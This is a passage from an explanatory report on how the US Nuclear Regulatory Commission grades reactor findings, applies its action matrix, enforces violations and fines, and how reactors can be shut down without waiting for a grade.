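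Outside reviewers have examined the grading process almost since the ROP began. The NRC's *ROP Evaluation* lists an audit of the process by the agency's Inspector General in August 2002 and a task group report that December. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on reactor oversight, GAO-06-1029, in September 2006, and the NRC responded that November. The NRC describes the outside reviews of the ROP as generally favorable, with some suggested improvements. In October 2016 it created the Inspection Finding Review Board as part of an effort to make the grading process more efficient, but the 2022 review showed that long delays continued.

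The NRC will probably make further changes to how it measures its performance. In 2025, while reviewing the ROP, NRC staff said they would establish new metrics to make oversight and inspection more efficient and timely while keeping them effective. One option would be a goal shorter than 255 days. But if the agency could still pause the clock, it would need to publish the total number of calendar days for anyone to know whether decisions were arriving sooner.

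### The time before anyone notices

Finding a fault sooner can matter more for safety than grading it faster, because operators cannot repair a fault that nobody has found. The NRC's 2026 cuts to baseline inspection and its recent difficulty keeping resident inspector posts filled could affect how long faults go unnoticed.

The effect of fewer inspections depends on the kind of fault. If an emergency feedwater pump breaks, operators will probably find out at its next test even if no inspector visits. A mistake in a design calculation may not show up in a routine test, so it could remain until an engineer checks the calculation or an emergency puts more demand on the equipment than the test did.

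The staff proposal behind the cuts, set out in King (2026), *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, would reduce baseline inspection at a typical site from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year. Reactor safety inspections would fall by 30%, emergency preparedness inspections by 56% and security inspections by 48%, although the security changes were part of a separate proposal.

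Engineering inspections are the most likely to catch hidden design flaws, and the NRC cut them the most. Under the old program, a site received one comprehensive engineering inspection of 490 hours and three narrower ones of 210 hours each over four years, or 280 hours a year. NRC staff proposed replacing them with a single 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners chose to hold it only once every three years (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). That averages about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the previous amount. A design mistake made just after one of these inspections could now go almost three years before the next one, unless someone else finds it first.

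NRC staff had substantial evidence that plants had become safer. Over 25 years, the yearly number of precursors, meaning events or equipment faults that could have been steps toward a serious accident, fell by about 60%. Since 2020, reactors have had roughly half as many sudden shutdowns each year as in the first five years of the ROP, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of greater-than-Green findings since 2015 has been about 70% lower than between 2000 and 2014. King attributes this drop largely to safer equipment and partly to changes in how the NRC grades security problems.

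Reduced inspection is unlikely to explain much of the decline in findings, because baseline inspection hours fell by only about 7% between 2000 and 2025. But plants achieved these results under the old level of inspection, so the results don't show that they would do as well with 38% less.

Inspection results from the pandemic suggest that some problems go unrecorded when inspectors spend less time looking for them. In 2020, three of the NRC's four regions could not complete their baseline inspections, and the number of Green findings fell to a low point. It then rose through 2024 as inspections recovered. The agency attributes both changes to the pandemic. Green findings are of very low significance, so the comparison cannot show whether inspectors missed anything serious.

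NRC staff acknowledged this risk in their proposal. They wrote that without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, "some latent issues may be missed", and that less inspection could delay the discovery of early signs of declining safety. They also had evidence that team inspections are not always the best way to find serious problems. In a review of ten years of findings, the procedure for checking how well licensees identify and fix their own problems had produced 972 findings. Twelve were White, and none of those came from the large team inspection held every two years. Staff wanted to drop the team inspection and give its work to resident inspectors. The commissioners kept it, but with a smaller team, a narrower scope and three years between visits.

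All this makes the resident inspectors more important, and the NRC has had trouble keeping their posts filled. Resident coverage across all sites fell from 95.5% in 2020 to 93.3% in 2022 and 92.0% in 2023. The number of sites with less than 90% coverage rose from nine to 14 and then 16 over the same years, before falling to nine in 2024 and seven in 2025, according to Aird.

The worst shortage in 2023 was in Region IV, where 15 of the 26 resident posts lost or gained an inspector during the year. Arkansas Nuclear One had 68.5% coverage. Two of its three resident posts became vacant in July. The NRC advertised the senior post four times, twice with a 50% relocation incentive, and got almost no applicants. One resident remained, but the site had fewer people to walk around the plant and read its logs.

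The coverage figures overstate how much time residents spend at their plants. When a permanent resident is on leave, in training or helping at another plant, the NRC counts the absence only if it lasts more than six consecutive weeks. In 2023 the agency also began counting temporary inspectors who stay at least two weeks, down from six. Coverage may therefore have fallen more between 2022 and 2023 than the figures show.

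Despite staff shortages, the NRC completed its required baseline inspections at every operating site in 2023. Vacancies are more likely to reduce the everyday observation that resident inspectors do between formal inspections. The effect is hard to judge because none of the NRC's yearly ratings measures how long faults go unnoticed. The agency did not complete the baseline program in 2025, but Aird attributes that to the government shutdown.

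The inspection cuts could make vacancies harder to cover. Regional offices have often sent inspectors to fill in at short-staffed sites, but NRC staff expect the new program to reduce the number of regional inspectors and want resident inspectors to fill in instead. Residents' baseline work falls by 232 hours a year at each site, but the NRC plans to use much of that time for engineering, security and emergency planning inspections, and for covering gaps elsewhere. A resident who spends two weeks helping at another plant has less time to notice problems at their own.

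The commissioners told staff to review the new engineering inspections 24 months after they begin, and the NRC aims to finish a wider assessment by December 2028. Staff can restore some inspections if safety performance declines significantly. But a hidden design flaw may not affect a plant's performance until the equipment has to work in an emergency, so the performance figures could look good for years even if inspectors were missing more of these flaws.

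## What does the NRC do once a color is final?

After settling a color, the NRC uses a five-column table called the action matrix to decide how much more inspection the plant needs and which official will deal with its managers. A plant with one White finding usually gets a single extra inspection, which may finish more than a year after someone identified the fault.

The matrix combines findings with performance indicators, which also have colors and turn White or worse when they cross set thresholds. If a finding and an indicator have the same underlying cause, the NRC does not count both.

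### The five columns

The NRC changed the criteria in May 2026. The table follows the current manual chapter, the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Column | What puts a plant there | NRC inspection | Who meets the licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only Green results, or White findings that the licensee identified itself | Baseline | No special meeting |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or more other White results | Baseline plus procedure 95001 | Regional branch chief or division director |
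| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow result | Baseline plus procedure 95002 | Head of the regional office |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Baseline plus procedure 95003 | Executive Director for Operations, the NRC's top staff official |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public | Special oversight of a plant that must stay shut | Executive Director for Operations, and the commissioners |

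In the second column, the licensee investigates the cause of its problem, and NRC inspectors review that investigation. The meeting afterwards can be a phone call. In the third column, the licensee must also consider whether a weak safety culture contributed to the problem, and NRC inspectors independently check how far the problem extends. The head of the regional office then normally meets the licensee in public.

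The NRC demands much more of plants in the fourth column. It expects the licensee to have outsiders assess its safety culture and to meet the commissioners within six months, although the commissioners can choose a later date. After the 95003 inspection, the NRC must issue a confirmatory action letter, which records the improvements the licensee has agreed to make. The plant stays in the column until inspectors confirm those improvements, even if all its findings are closed. The NRC says real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters.

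A reactor can keep running throughout this time. NRC managers must consider stronger measures, including a shutdown order, but they are only required to issue a confirmatory action letter. The NRC encourages its regional offices to inspect a few important areas before the licensee finishes its own analysis, so that managers can decide sooner whether the plant should continue operating.

### White findings no longer add up

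Until May 2026, a plant could reach the third column under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2021) by accumulating three White results in the same cornerstone or the same broader area of performance. Now a plant stays in the second column no matter how many White results it has.

In 2025, NRC staff proposed dropping the rule that moves a plant to the third column for accumulated White results. Gavrilas (2025) argued in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* that each White finding represents a certain level of risk and should get its own response. The agency already treated Green findings this way. No plant had moved to the third column under the rule since 2015, and dropping it would free inspectors for other work. But staff acknowledged that a plant with persistent problems might then stay in the second column for too long. It would also miss the 95002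 inspection, in which the NRC independently judges whether safety culture contributed to the problem.

Three of the five commissioners supported the change, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026). Crowell and Marzano did not. Crowell argued in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that a rule nobody had triggered in ten years might be working as intended. Marzano argued in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* that the decision was premature. The NRC was also about to stop counting White findings that licensees had identified themselves. Marzano pointed out that this could leave far fewer White findings, so a plant that still accumulated three might really be in decline.

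Nieh (2025), one of the supporters, noted in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* that the NRC had not designed the ROP to predict declining performance. Nieh trusted resident inspectors to notice signs of decline and raise them with the licensee. That depends on residents having enough time at their own plants, and the NRC has had trouble filling resident posts.

The ten-year record does not clearly favor either side. Dropping the old rule earlier would have affected few plants, but for that reason it would also have saved little inspection time.

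The change could affect V.C. Summer. The plant was already in the second column because workers had not properly refurbished a circuit breaker, which left a cooling water pump inoperable, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The final and preliminary White findings about its emergency feedwater pump followed in March 2026. Three White findings that counted at the same time could have moved the plant to the third column under the old criteria, but they cannot under the new ones.

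The NRC's other change was to leave White findings out of the matrix when licensees identified them, to reward licensees for finding their own problems. The NRC still follows up on these findings, but with a smaller inspection than the usual 95001. Gavrilas estimates that licensees identified about 20% of the White findings from 2015 to 2024, although older inspection reports do not always make clear who deserved the credit. Staff expected some arguments over whether a licensee had earned the credit, and warned that leaving these findings out of the matrix could hide a decline.

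A separate exception covers old design mistakes, which fewer engineering inspections might leave undiscovered. The NRC can leave such a mistake out of the plant's overall assessment, whatever its color, if the licensee finds it through a voluntary review and fixes it within a reasonable time. Routine checks must also have been unlikely to catch the mistake, and it must not reflect how the plant works today. The NRC still carries out a supplemental inspection for that one problem.

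### When a finding starts and stops counting

The NRC enters a finding in the matrix only once its color is final, and then backdates it. The start date is normally the date of the exit meeting at which inspectors told the licensee about the apparent violation or finding. For findings in the quarterly reports that cover resident inspectors' work, it is normally the last day of the quarter. The finding counts from the first day of the quarter that contains its start date.

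In the earlier timetable for a failed pump, the exit meeting was on May 1 and the NRC settled the color on September 13. A White finding would count from April 1, 165 days before the color was final. In a real case, the NRC settled a White finding about loudspeakers at the two Watts Bar reactors in December 2025, but Nuclear News lists it under the third quarter, which began on July 1.

Backdating can also put a plant in a higher column. The NRC describes a plant that is in the third column because of one Yellow finding:

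- In the middle of the first quarter, the plant passes its supplemental inspection and the finding closes.
- In March, inspectors tell the licensee about a second problem.
- Near the end of June, the NRC decides that the second problem is also Yellow.

The second finding counts from January 1, so the NRC treats the plant as having had two Yellow findings at once, even though the first had closed before inspectors presented the second. The NRC moves the plant to the fourth column, effective January 1, and must schedule a 95003 inspection.

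Backdating prevents a licensee from benefiting when the NRC is slow to choose a color, since two findings from the same quarter still count together. But the NRC cannot go back and carry out the extra inspections the plant would have received if the color had been ready in January.

When a plant changes column, the NRC should tell the licensee in the final color letter or within two weeks of it, unless a regular assessment letter is due within four weeks. The finding keeps counting during an appeal unless the NRC changes its color.

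Performance indicators take longer to have an effect because licensees report them about 21 days after each quarter ends. If an indicator crossed a threshold in early January, the NRC's letter might not arrive until mid-May. The regional office can start planning an inspection earlier if it expects the change, but it cannot move the plant to a different level of oversight until it has the final data.

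A finding stops counting on the date of the exit meeting for a successful supplemental inspection, but the plant doesn't officially change column until the NRC issues the report and a letter. Until 2023, a finding counted for at least four quarters, however quickly the licensee fixed the problem. Ending that minimum rewarded prompt repairs, but it also made several findings less likely to count at the same time. The 2026 changes therefore weakened a route to the third column that had already become less likely.

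If an indicator returns to Green before the inspection, the plant still has to pass the inspection before it can leave the higher column.

### The wait for a supplemental inspection

The NRC aims to hold the exit meeting for a supplemental inspection within 180 days of the licensee saying it is ready. It rates itself green if at most one inspection in a year misses this goal, yellow if two do, and red if three or more do.

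The licensee controls when the 180 days start. This makes sense because inspectors are mainly checking the licensee's own investigation and repairs, and would learn little from half-finished work. But a slow licensee can add months to the total without making the NRC miss its goal. The main pressure on the licensee is that the plant stays in the higher column until it passes the inspection. If it fails, the finding stays open and inspectors have to return.

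The table continues the pump example and uses the full time allowed at each step. It assumes the licensee needs 60 days after the final color to prepare for the inspection, a figure invented for this example.

| Event | Days since the failed test | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pump fails its test | 0 | January 1 |
| NRC settles the color as White | 255 | September 13 |
| Licensee says it is ready | 315 | November 12 |
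| Supplemental inspection ends | 495 | May 11 of the next year |

The whole process takes about 16 months, and the NRC meets both of its time goals. The pump itself would probably have been working again within days of the failed test, but the NRC takes that long to confirm that the licensee has dealt with the reasons it failed, such as poor maintenance that could also affect other equipment.

The NRC seems to meet the 180-day goal fairly well. Its rating for this goal was green in 2024, so at most one supplemental inspection was late that year. But a finding can still stay open for a year or more. South Texas Project Unit 2 was in the second column for 2025 because of a finding that Nuclear News dates to the fourth quarter of 2024, so the finding had been open for at least a year by the end of 2025. The 180-day goal covers only the inspection, and the wait could also have come from the grading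 or the company's preparation.

### The column where a plant may not run

The fifth column is for a licensee that the NRC no longer trusts to run its plant safely. No set number of colored findings puts a plant there. The NRC's examples include several serious violations, a loss of confidence that the plant still matches its approved design, and managers who repeatedly fail to stop earlier problems from coming back.

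A plant in this column is not allowed to operate, and the NRC orders it to shut down. The agency generally expects a plant to reach the fourth column and go through a 95003 inspection before it is placed in this one, but does not require it. For plants in the fourth column, NRC managers must consider every quarter whether performance has become unacceptable.

No plant was in the fifth column for 2025, and there is no sign that any has entered it in recent years. Gavrilas's 2025 review mentions only two plants that had moved as far as the third column since 2016.

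Some badly run plants may have had to stay shut even though the fifth column is empty, because the NRC has a separate process for plants that are already shut down with serious performance or operational problems. A licensee might close its reactor voluntarily and agree in a confirmatory action letter on what it must fix. NRC managers could then use this process without ever declaring the plant's performance unacceptable. The matrix also does not restrict the agency's legal power to act in an emergency, so NRC officials can stop a plant without first moving it through the columns.

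### Departing from the matrix

In rare cases the NRC can give a plant more or less attention than its column requires, without moving it to another column. It calls this a deviation. The NRC might do this when a finding is unusual and its color would lead to an inappropriate response.

To deviate from the normal response, the regional office must explain in writing why that response is unsuitable and what it wants to do instead. The director of the headquarters office for reactor regulation must agree, and then the Executive Director for Operations must approve the deviation and inform the commissioners. The NRC notifies the licensee and then publishes the decision. Staff must also consider whether the case shows that the ROP's guidance needs to change.

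The approvals make it harder for a regional office to treat one plant more harshly or leniently than another. Such uneven treatment was a common complaint before the ROP. The approvals also slow the response to anything the matrix does not cover. The NRC discourages frequent deviations by rating itself green only if it makes no more than one a year.

Deviations may become more important now that White findings are no longer counted together. Gavrilas suggested using them to increase oversight of a plant with several White findings. Under the old rule, the third White finding automatically triggered the larger inspection. Now a regional office has to decide that the plant needs more attention and persuade two senior officials.

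### Good performance or a high bar?

The NRC (2026) placed 90 of the 95 reactors in the first column for 2025 and five in the second: Hope Creek, South Texas Project Unit 2, V.C. Summer and the two Watts Bar reactors, which shared the loudspeaker problem. One of the 90, Palisades, had not yet restarted. For 2024, 85 of 94 reactors were in the first column and nine were in the second.

The NRC announced the 2025 results about two months before its *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) replaced the previous version of the manual chapter on May 14, so they don't reflect the looser criteria. A future rise in the number of plants in the first column could partly reflect the decision to stop counting White findings that licensees identified themselves.

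The simplest explanation for the 2025 results is that plants are performing well. Good evidence outside the matrix supports this, including the 60% fall in accident precursors over 25 years. Even Marzano, who did not support ending the accumulation of White findings, said the industry had improved markedly.

But the NRC rarely escalates. Gavrilas counted 84 greater-than-Green findings from 2015 to 2024, or about eight a year across the country. Green findings don't count in the matrix, however many a plant has, and a White finding normally brings only one extra inspection. So a plant could decline for some time through small problems without leaving the first column.

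The NRC has tried to catch this kind of decline by looking for common causes, such as human error, among a site's findings. When enough findings share a cause, the agency records a "cross-cutting theme" in its letter to the licensee. In an earlier NRC review that Gavrilas cites, plants with such a theme were at least twice as likely to leave the first column within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have an accident precursor. Small findings therefore seem to give some warning of larger problems, even though the matrix does not use them.

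The NRC now records a theme only if a licensee has at least 20 findings in a year related to human performance, or at least 12 related to how it finds and fixes problems. Before 2015, four findings with the same specific cause were enough. If the agency had kept that threshold, it would have recorded 89 themes between 2015 and Gavrilas's review, but licensees reached the higher thresholds only 18 times. About half of the 89 themes would have lasted for only one assessment period. Some of those licensees may have fixed a real problem quickly, while others may just have had an unlucky run of findings.

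## When does a finding bring a formal violation or a fine, and how long does that take?

If a White, Yellow or Red finding involves a broken rule, the NRC normally sends the notice of violation in the same letter as the final color, so the 255-day goal covers both. The NRC handles suspected deliberate wrongdoing through traditional enforcement instead. When a case needs an investigation, the agency can take almost two years to issue a notice, even if it meets its own goals. Fines are rare at reactors, and the NRC proposed none against a reactor licensee in 2024 or 2025.

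The NRC's Enforcement Policy, which the agency first published in 1980, covers both routes. The current revision took effect on February 27, 2026 (NRC, 2026).

### Violations that come with a color

The panel that chooses a finding's color also decides on the violation. The NRC must tell its commissioners three working days before it sends the licensee a final color with a notice of violation.

Part of the wait for a notice is time the licensee has to respond. Guidance that took effect in January 2025 gave licensees 40 days from receiving the preliminary letter to reply in writing or attend a conference, almost half of the 90 days the NRC allows between that letter and the finding's final color.

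Hope Creek, a plant in New Jersey, received a notice this way for a White finding on September 4, 2025. Water had got into the lubricating oil of an emergency diesel generator, and the licensee had not promptly found and corrected the problem, according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*.

The NRC does not normally consider a fine for a violation like this unless it had actual consequences. The extra inspection that follows from the action matrix usually matters more to the licensee than a fine.

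Green findings rarely lead to a formal notice. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the NRC recorded 364 reactor violations that were either Green or at the lowest severity level. It issued formal notices for two and treated the other 362 as non-cited violations. A licensee can contest a non-cited violation. At Palisades, the NRC gave the company 30 days from the date of the inspection report to do so. In 2024, licensees of all kinds disputed only five violations, four of them Green, and the agency withdrew none, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*.

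### When the NRC uses severity levels

A finding's color measures how much the problem added to the danger, so it is a poor measure of dishonesty. A falsified safety record may not raise the chance of core damage by any amount an analyst could calculate. But the NRC relies on licensees' records, and it cannot oversee a plant properly if people there make them up.

For willful violations, obstruction and actual harm, the NRC therefore uses severity levels instead. Level I is the most serious and Level IV the least, although even a Level IV violation is more than minor. "Willful" covers careless disregard for the rules as well as deliberate misconduct, and the NRC can raise a violation's severity level because it was willful. For companies, escalated enforcement begins at Level III.

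An escalated violation does not automatically bring a fine. For a Level III violation that was not willful, the NRC looks at the licensee's record over the past two years or the past two inspections, whichever is longer. If this is the first such violation in that time, the licensee can avoid a fine by taking adequate steps to prevent a repeat. If it is not the first, the licensee must also have found the violation itself. The NRC can decide not to propose a fine even when a licensee fails these tests.

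This leaves a lot to the judgment of NRC staff, as Crowell acknowledged in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* (2025). Crowell wanted severity levels to follow the risk or the safety and security significance of the underlying problem as closely as possible.

In 2025 the NRC took 71 escalated actions across all the industries it regulates, and 56 of them were notices without a fine, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Reactors accounted for 23 of the 71. The NRC considers a large share of notices without fines a good result because it believes this shows that most licensees find and correct their own violations. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because a licensee with a clean recent record can avoid a fine even if an NRC inspector found the violation, and the agency seldom considers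 fines for colored findings.

Even falsified records do not always lead to a fine. At the Hatch plant in Georgia, a senior radiation protection technician falsified records of radiation and contamination surveys, which the plant needs to protect its workers. On August 27, 2024, the NRC issued the licensee a Level III notice without a fine.

### From investigation to hearing

When someone may have broken a rule on purpose, or punished an employee for raising a safety concern, the case can go to the NRC's Office of Investigations. The agency set up this office in 1982 and staffs it with experienced federal criminal investigators. Many cases end at this stage. In 2024 the office confirmed willful wrongdoing in nine cases and did not confirm it in 41.

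When investigators find a safety problem during an investigation, they promptly report it to the NRC's technical staff, according to the agency's *Office of Investigations Annual Report*. A repair therefore does not have to wait for the investigation to end.

After an investigation, an enforcement panel of NRC officials considers whether the agency should act. Since 2016, the NRC has used a streamlined version of the panel for traditional enforcement cases that do not need long discussion. Cases that began with an ordinary inspection can also go to a panel without an investigation.

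The licensee can then give its side at a predecisional enforcement conference, before the NRC decides what to do. The agency may offer mediation instead, in which a neutral mediator helps the two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one. The NRC can offer mediation before the conference, after it has issued a notice and proposed a fine, or after it has imposed the fine but before the licensee asks for a hearing.

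If the case does not settle, the NRC can issue a notice of violation together with a proposed fine. In October 2026 it proposed fining Acuren Inspection $36,000 for four violations in its industrial radiography work in Alaska, which uses radiation to examine materials. The NRC had already considered the company's written response and its completed and planned corrections. The company could pay, contest the fine or request mediation, and had 30 days to choose, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Proposes $36,000 Civil Penalty Against Acuren Inspection* (2026).

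If a licensee's objections do not persuade the NRC, the agency can issue an order imposing the fine. The licensee can then ask for a hearing. Cases seldom get this far. In 2024 the NRC issued one order imposing a fine on a licensee, and no enforcement action led to a hearing.

The NRC identified six apparent violations at the Quad Cities nuclear plant in Illinois after an event in which a reactor pressure vessel valve was in the wrong position. The agency and the plant's licensee met for mediation on June 17 and 18, 2025. The licensee promised wide-ranging corrections, and in return the NRC did not cite the violations or propose a fine. On July 16 the NRC issued a confirmatory order, which made the agreed changes legally binding.

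The order came 28 days after mediation ended. That covers only the last stage of the case, and the full duration can't be calculated because the NRC's account does not date the valve event. Orders took longer to follow mediation in two 2024 cases, neither against a reactor licensee. The order came after 62 days for Mistras Group, whose case concerned falsified calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear plants, and after 99 days for Curium, which had a contamination accident involving a medical isotope cask.

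Mediation usually gets the NRC broader improvements than it could get by requiring the licensee to comply with the rule it broke, but the agency gives up its formal finding of a violation. A company worried about its record may care more about avoiding that finding than about avoiding the fine.

### How long traditional enforcement takes

The NRC has separate time goals for cases with and without an investigation, and in 2024 it met both in every case.

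| | Without an investigation | With an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 160 days | 330 days |
| Clock normally starts | at the inspection's exit meeting | when NRC staff receive the investigators' report |
| Cases in 2024 | 51 | 10 |
| Average time in 2024 | 101 days | 229 days |

The ten investigated cases took between 147 and 296 days. Cases without an investigation averaged between 101 and 112 days each year from 2020 to 2024, even though the number of cases more than doubled. For investigated cases, the yearly average ranged from 174 to 278 days. Morgan Lewis' summary of the 2025 results gives the number of actions but not how long they took.

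These averages may not be a good guide to reactor cases. About three-quarters of the NRC's escalated actions in 2024 involved users of nuclear materials, such as radiography companies, and their cases may be simpler.

The 330 days leave out the investigation itself, which is the bigger problem. The Office of Investigations aims to finish at least 90% of its reactor and materials investigations within 12 months. In the year to September 2025, it closed 62, all within that limit, and cut its average case time by 18%. The table below shows a case that uses all the time allowed at each stage.

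| Event | Days since the investigation opened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation opens | 0 | January 1 |
| NRC staff receive the investigators' report | 365 | January 1 of the next year |
| NRC issues the notice and proposes a fine | 695 | November 27 of the next year |
| Licensee's reply is due | 725 | December 27 of the next year |

If the staff took the 2024 average of 229 days instead of the full 330, the notice would come after 594 days, or about 19 and a half months. Either total could be longer if the Department of Justice considers criminal charges, because the NRC does not start counting the days until it learns that the department has declined to prosecute. The same applies when a case depends on a decision by the Department of Labor. An investigation also cannot open until someone suspects wrongdoing.

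The 160-day goal also leaves out some time in cases without an investigation. At Palisades, inspectors discussed their results with the licensee on August 12, 2026, 145 days after they finished the inspection. The violations they found were too minor for the goal to apply. If it had applied, the count would have started that day, and the NRC could have issued a notice 305 days after the inspection and still met the goal.

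The 160-day goal also applies to notices that come with a White, Yellow or Red finding, so these cases have two deadlines. In the earlier example of a failed pump, the exit meeting was on May 1 and the final color was due 135 days later, on September 13. If the NRC sent the letter on October 8 instead, it would meet the 160-day goal exactly but miss the 255-day goal by 25 days. The 255-day goal is stricter unless the exit meeting takes place within 95 days of someone identifying the problem.

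### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to reform itself. The order has so far had little visible effect on how the agency punishes violations. The NRC revised its Enforcement Policy in February 2026, but its staff had begun that project long before the order. The agency asked for public comments on the changes in December 2020, so even this fairly modest update took more than five years.

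The revision mostly clarifies existing practice. According to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), the revision explains how the NRC gives licensees credit for finding a violation and correcting it promptly, and defines terms such as "repetitive" and "isolated". The NRC now calculates a fine using the amounts in force when it assesses the penalty, not when the violation happened. The agency also removed its descriptions of what each color means, so that it can change the ROP without rewriting the policy. The commissioners approved the revision in November 2025 and told staff to propose any further changes the executive order requires, so a larger revision could follow.

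Changes to the staff's enforcement manual may do more to speed up cases. In July 2026 the NRC added a "graded approach" to enforcement panels, which it says makes them more efficient to run (*Enforcement Manual Change Notice*, 2026). It also told staff to keep their effort on a disputed violation in proportion to the dispute. It is too early to know whether either change has shortened cases.

The NRC has also changed parts of 10 CFR Part 2, the federal regulations that set its procedures for hearings, orders and fines. In November 2025 it used the executive order to rescind a few procedural rules that it considered duplicative or inconsistent with the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). In May 2026 the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) gave the agency more flexibility in the hearings it must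 hold before granting some licenses.

A third rule, announced on October 30, 2026, sets schedules for contested hearings. The NRC wants to complete most of them in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). But both this rule and the one from May concern license applications, so neither is likely to speed up enforcement. Faster enforcement hearings would probably save little time anyway, since licensees rarely ask for one.

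### What a notice or a fine requires

| Instrument | What the licensee must do | Does it stop the reactor? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cited violation | Correct the problem | No |
| Notice of violation | Correct the problem and, unless the NRC says otherwise, reply in writing | No |
| Civil penalty (fine) | Pay or dispute it | No |
| Confirmatory order after mediation | Carry out the agreed changes | Only if the agreement includes a shutdown |

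The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day, and the NRC chose not to raise it for 2026, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). At that rate, one violation lasting 30 days could cost a licensee about $11.2 million.

The 12 fines that the NRC proposed in 2025 totaled $203,400, an average of $16,950, which is less than 5% of the maximum fine for a single day. None involved a reactor. Reactor fines start from a higher base amount, so a typical reactor fine would probably be larger. In 2021 reactors accounted for a substantial part of the total.

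Even $11.2 million is small next to the hundreds of millions of dollars that a long shutdown could cost the licensee of a plant on the old Watch List. A fine might still matter to managers because it brings publicity or draws their board's attention to a problem. But a fine that might arrive a year or two later probably wouldn't stop a company willing to keep running a reactor with a serious fault.

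A licensee can answer a notice on time, pay its fine and keep the reactor running throughout. If the fault is still dangerous, the NRC needs to issue an order to force a shutdown, unless the plant's technical specifications already require the reactor to shut down.

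## How quickly can a reactor be stopped without waiting for a color?

A reactor can be stopped without waiting for a colored finding. Its protection system can stop it in seconds, and its license can require operators to shut it down within hours or days of a fault. NRC officials can also order a shutdown, which took them seven days at the Peach Bottom plant in 1987.

| Route | Who acts | How long it takes | Does it stop the reactor? |
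|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trip | The protection system | Seconds | Yes |
| Operator shutdown | The operators | Seconds for a manual trip, hours for a gradual shutdown | Yes |
| Technical specifications | The operators, as the license requires | Hours to days | Yes, if they miss the repair deadline |
| Prompt event report | The licensee | Usually one to eight hours | No, but the NRC may act on it |
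| Confirmatory action letter | The licensee and the NRC, by agreement | No fixed time | Often keeps a stopped reactor shut |
| Immediately effective order | Senior NRC officials | No fixed time | Yes, if it orders a shutdown |

### Automatic trips and operator shutdowns

The protection system compares readings such as power, pressure and water level with preset limits. When enough sensors show that a reading has passed its limit, the system inserts the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Engineers call this a trip, or scram.

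Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, without asking the NRC or the company's executives. A resident inspector can only warn the operators. For a less urgent problem, the operators usually lower the power gradually over several hours, which is easier on the equipment.

Some danger remains after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat as it decays. This heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown and roughly half a percent a day later. For a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, so the plant still needs working pumps to cool the fuel.

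Automatic trips protect only against dangers that the designers expected and the sensors can measure, which do not include operators being asleep.

### Shutdown deadlines in the license

A plant's technical specifications set deadlines for responding to many faults that are not urgent enough for a trip. The NRC publishes standard versions, which most licensees have adapted for their own plants. In the version for Westinghouse-designed reactors, operators typically have 72 hours to restore an emergency feedwater train. If they miss that deadline, they have six more hours to stop the chain reaction.

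Suppose a pump fails its test at 06:00 on January 1. If the operators can't get it working by 06:00 on January 4, they must stop the reactor by noon that day. The plant could run for at most 78 hours with the broken pump. The NRC's target date for deciding the color of the finding would still be more than 250 days away.

The standard specifications also contain a general clause for situations the specific deadlines do not cover. It gives operators one hour to begin preparing for a shutdown and sets deadlines for reaching three progressively safer states. All the times run from the moment the clause applies, which in this example is noon on January 1.

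| Time allowed | What the operators must have done | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Begun action to shut down | 13:00, January 1 |
| 7 hours | Reached hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped | 19:00, January 1 |
| 13 hours | Reached hot shutdown, with the cooling water below 350°F | 01:00, January 2 |
| 37 hours | Reached cold shutdown, with the water at 200°F or less | 01:00, January 3 |

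If they repair the equipment along the way, they can usually call off the shutdown.

Operators can meet the deadlines quickly because the NRC and the licensee settled them in advance. Operators do not have to decide who was to blame or calculate how much danger the fault added. The NRC says its grading process does not excuse a licensee from following its technical specifications.

The deadlines have exceptions. Many licensees have permission to use a risk model to extend some repair times to a maximum of 30 days. The NRC can also let a plant run briefly past a deadline, for example when a shutdown would be riskier than a slightly longer repair. If all the emergency feedwater trains fail at a Westinghouse plant, the standard specifications suspend the shutdown requirement until operators restore one of them, because cooling the reactor after a shutdown might require the failed equipment.

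The bigger weakness is that a deadline is no use until someone recognizes the fault, which took about 161 days at Seabrook. Even then, the licensee's own staff are usually the first to judge whether the equipment can still do its job.

### Event reports and special inspections

Licensees must report certain events to the NRC's operations center within hours. The NRC says one purpose is to let it act immediately if the public needs protection. The deadlines below come from *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

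| Event | Latest time to notify the NRC |
|---|---|
| The licensee declares an emergency | 1 hour |
| Operators depart from the technical specifications to deal with an emergency | 1 hour |
| Operators begin a shutdown that the technical specifications require | 4 hours |
| The protection system trips a running reactor, outside a planned test | 4 hours |
| The licensee finds serious damage to one of the plant's main safety barriers | 8 hours |

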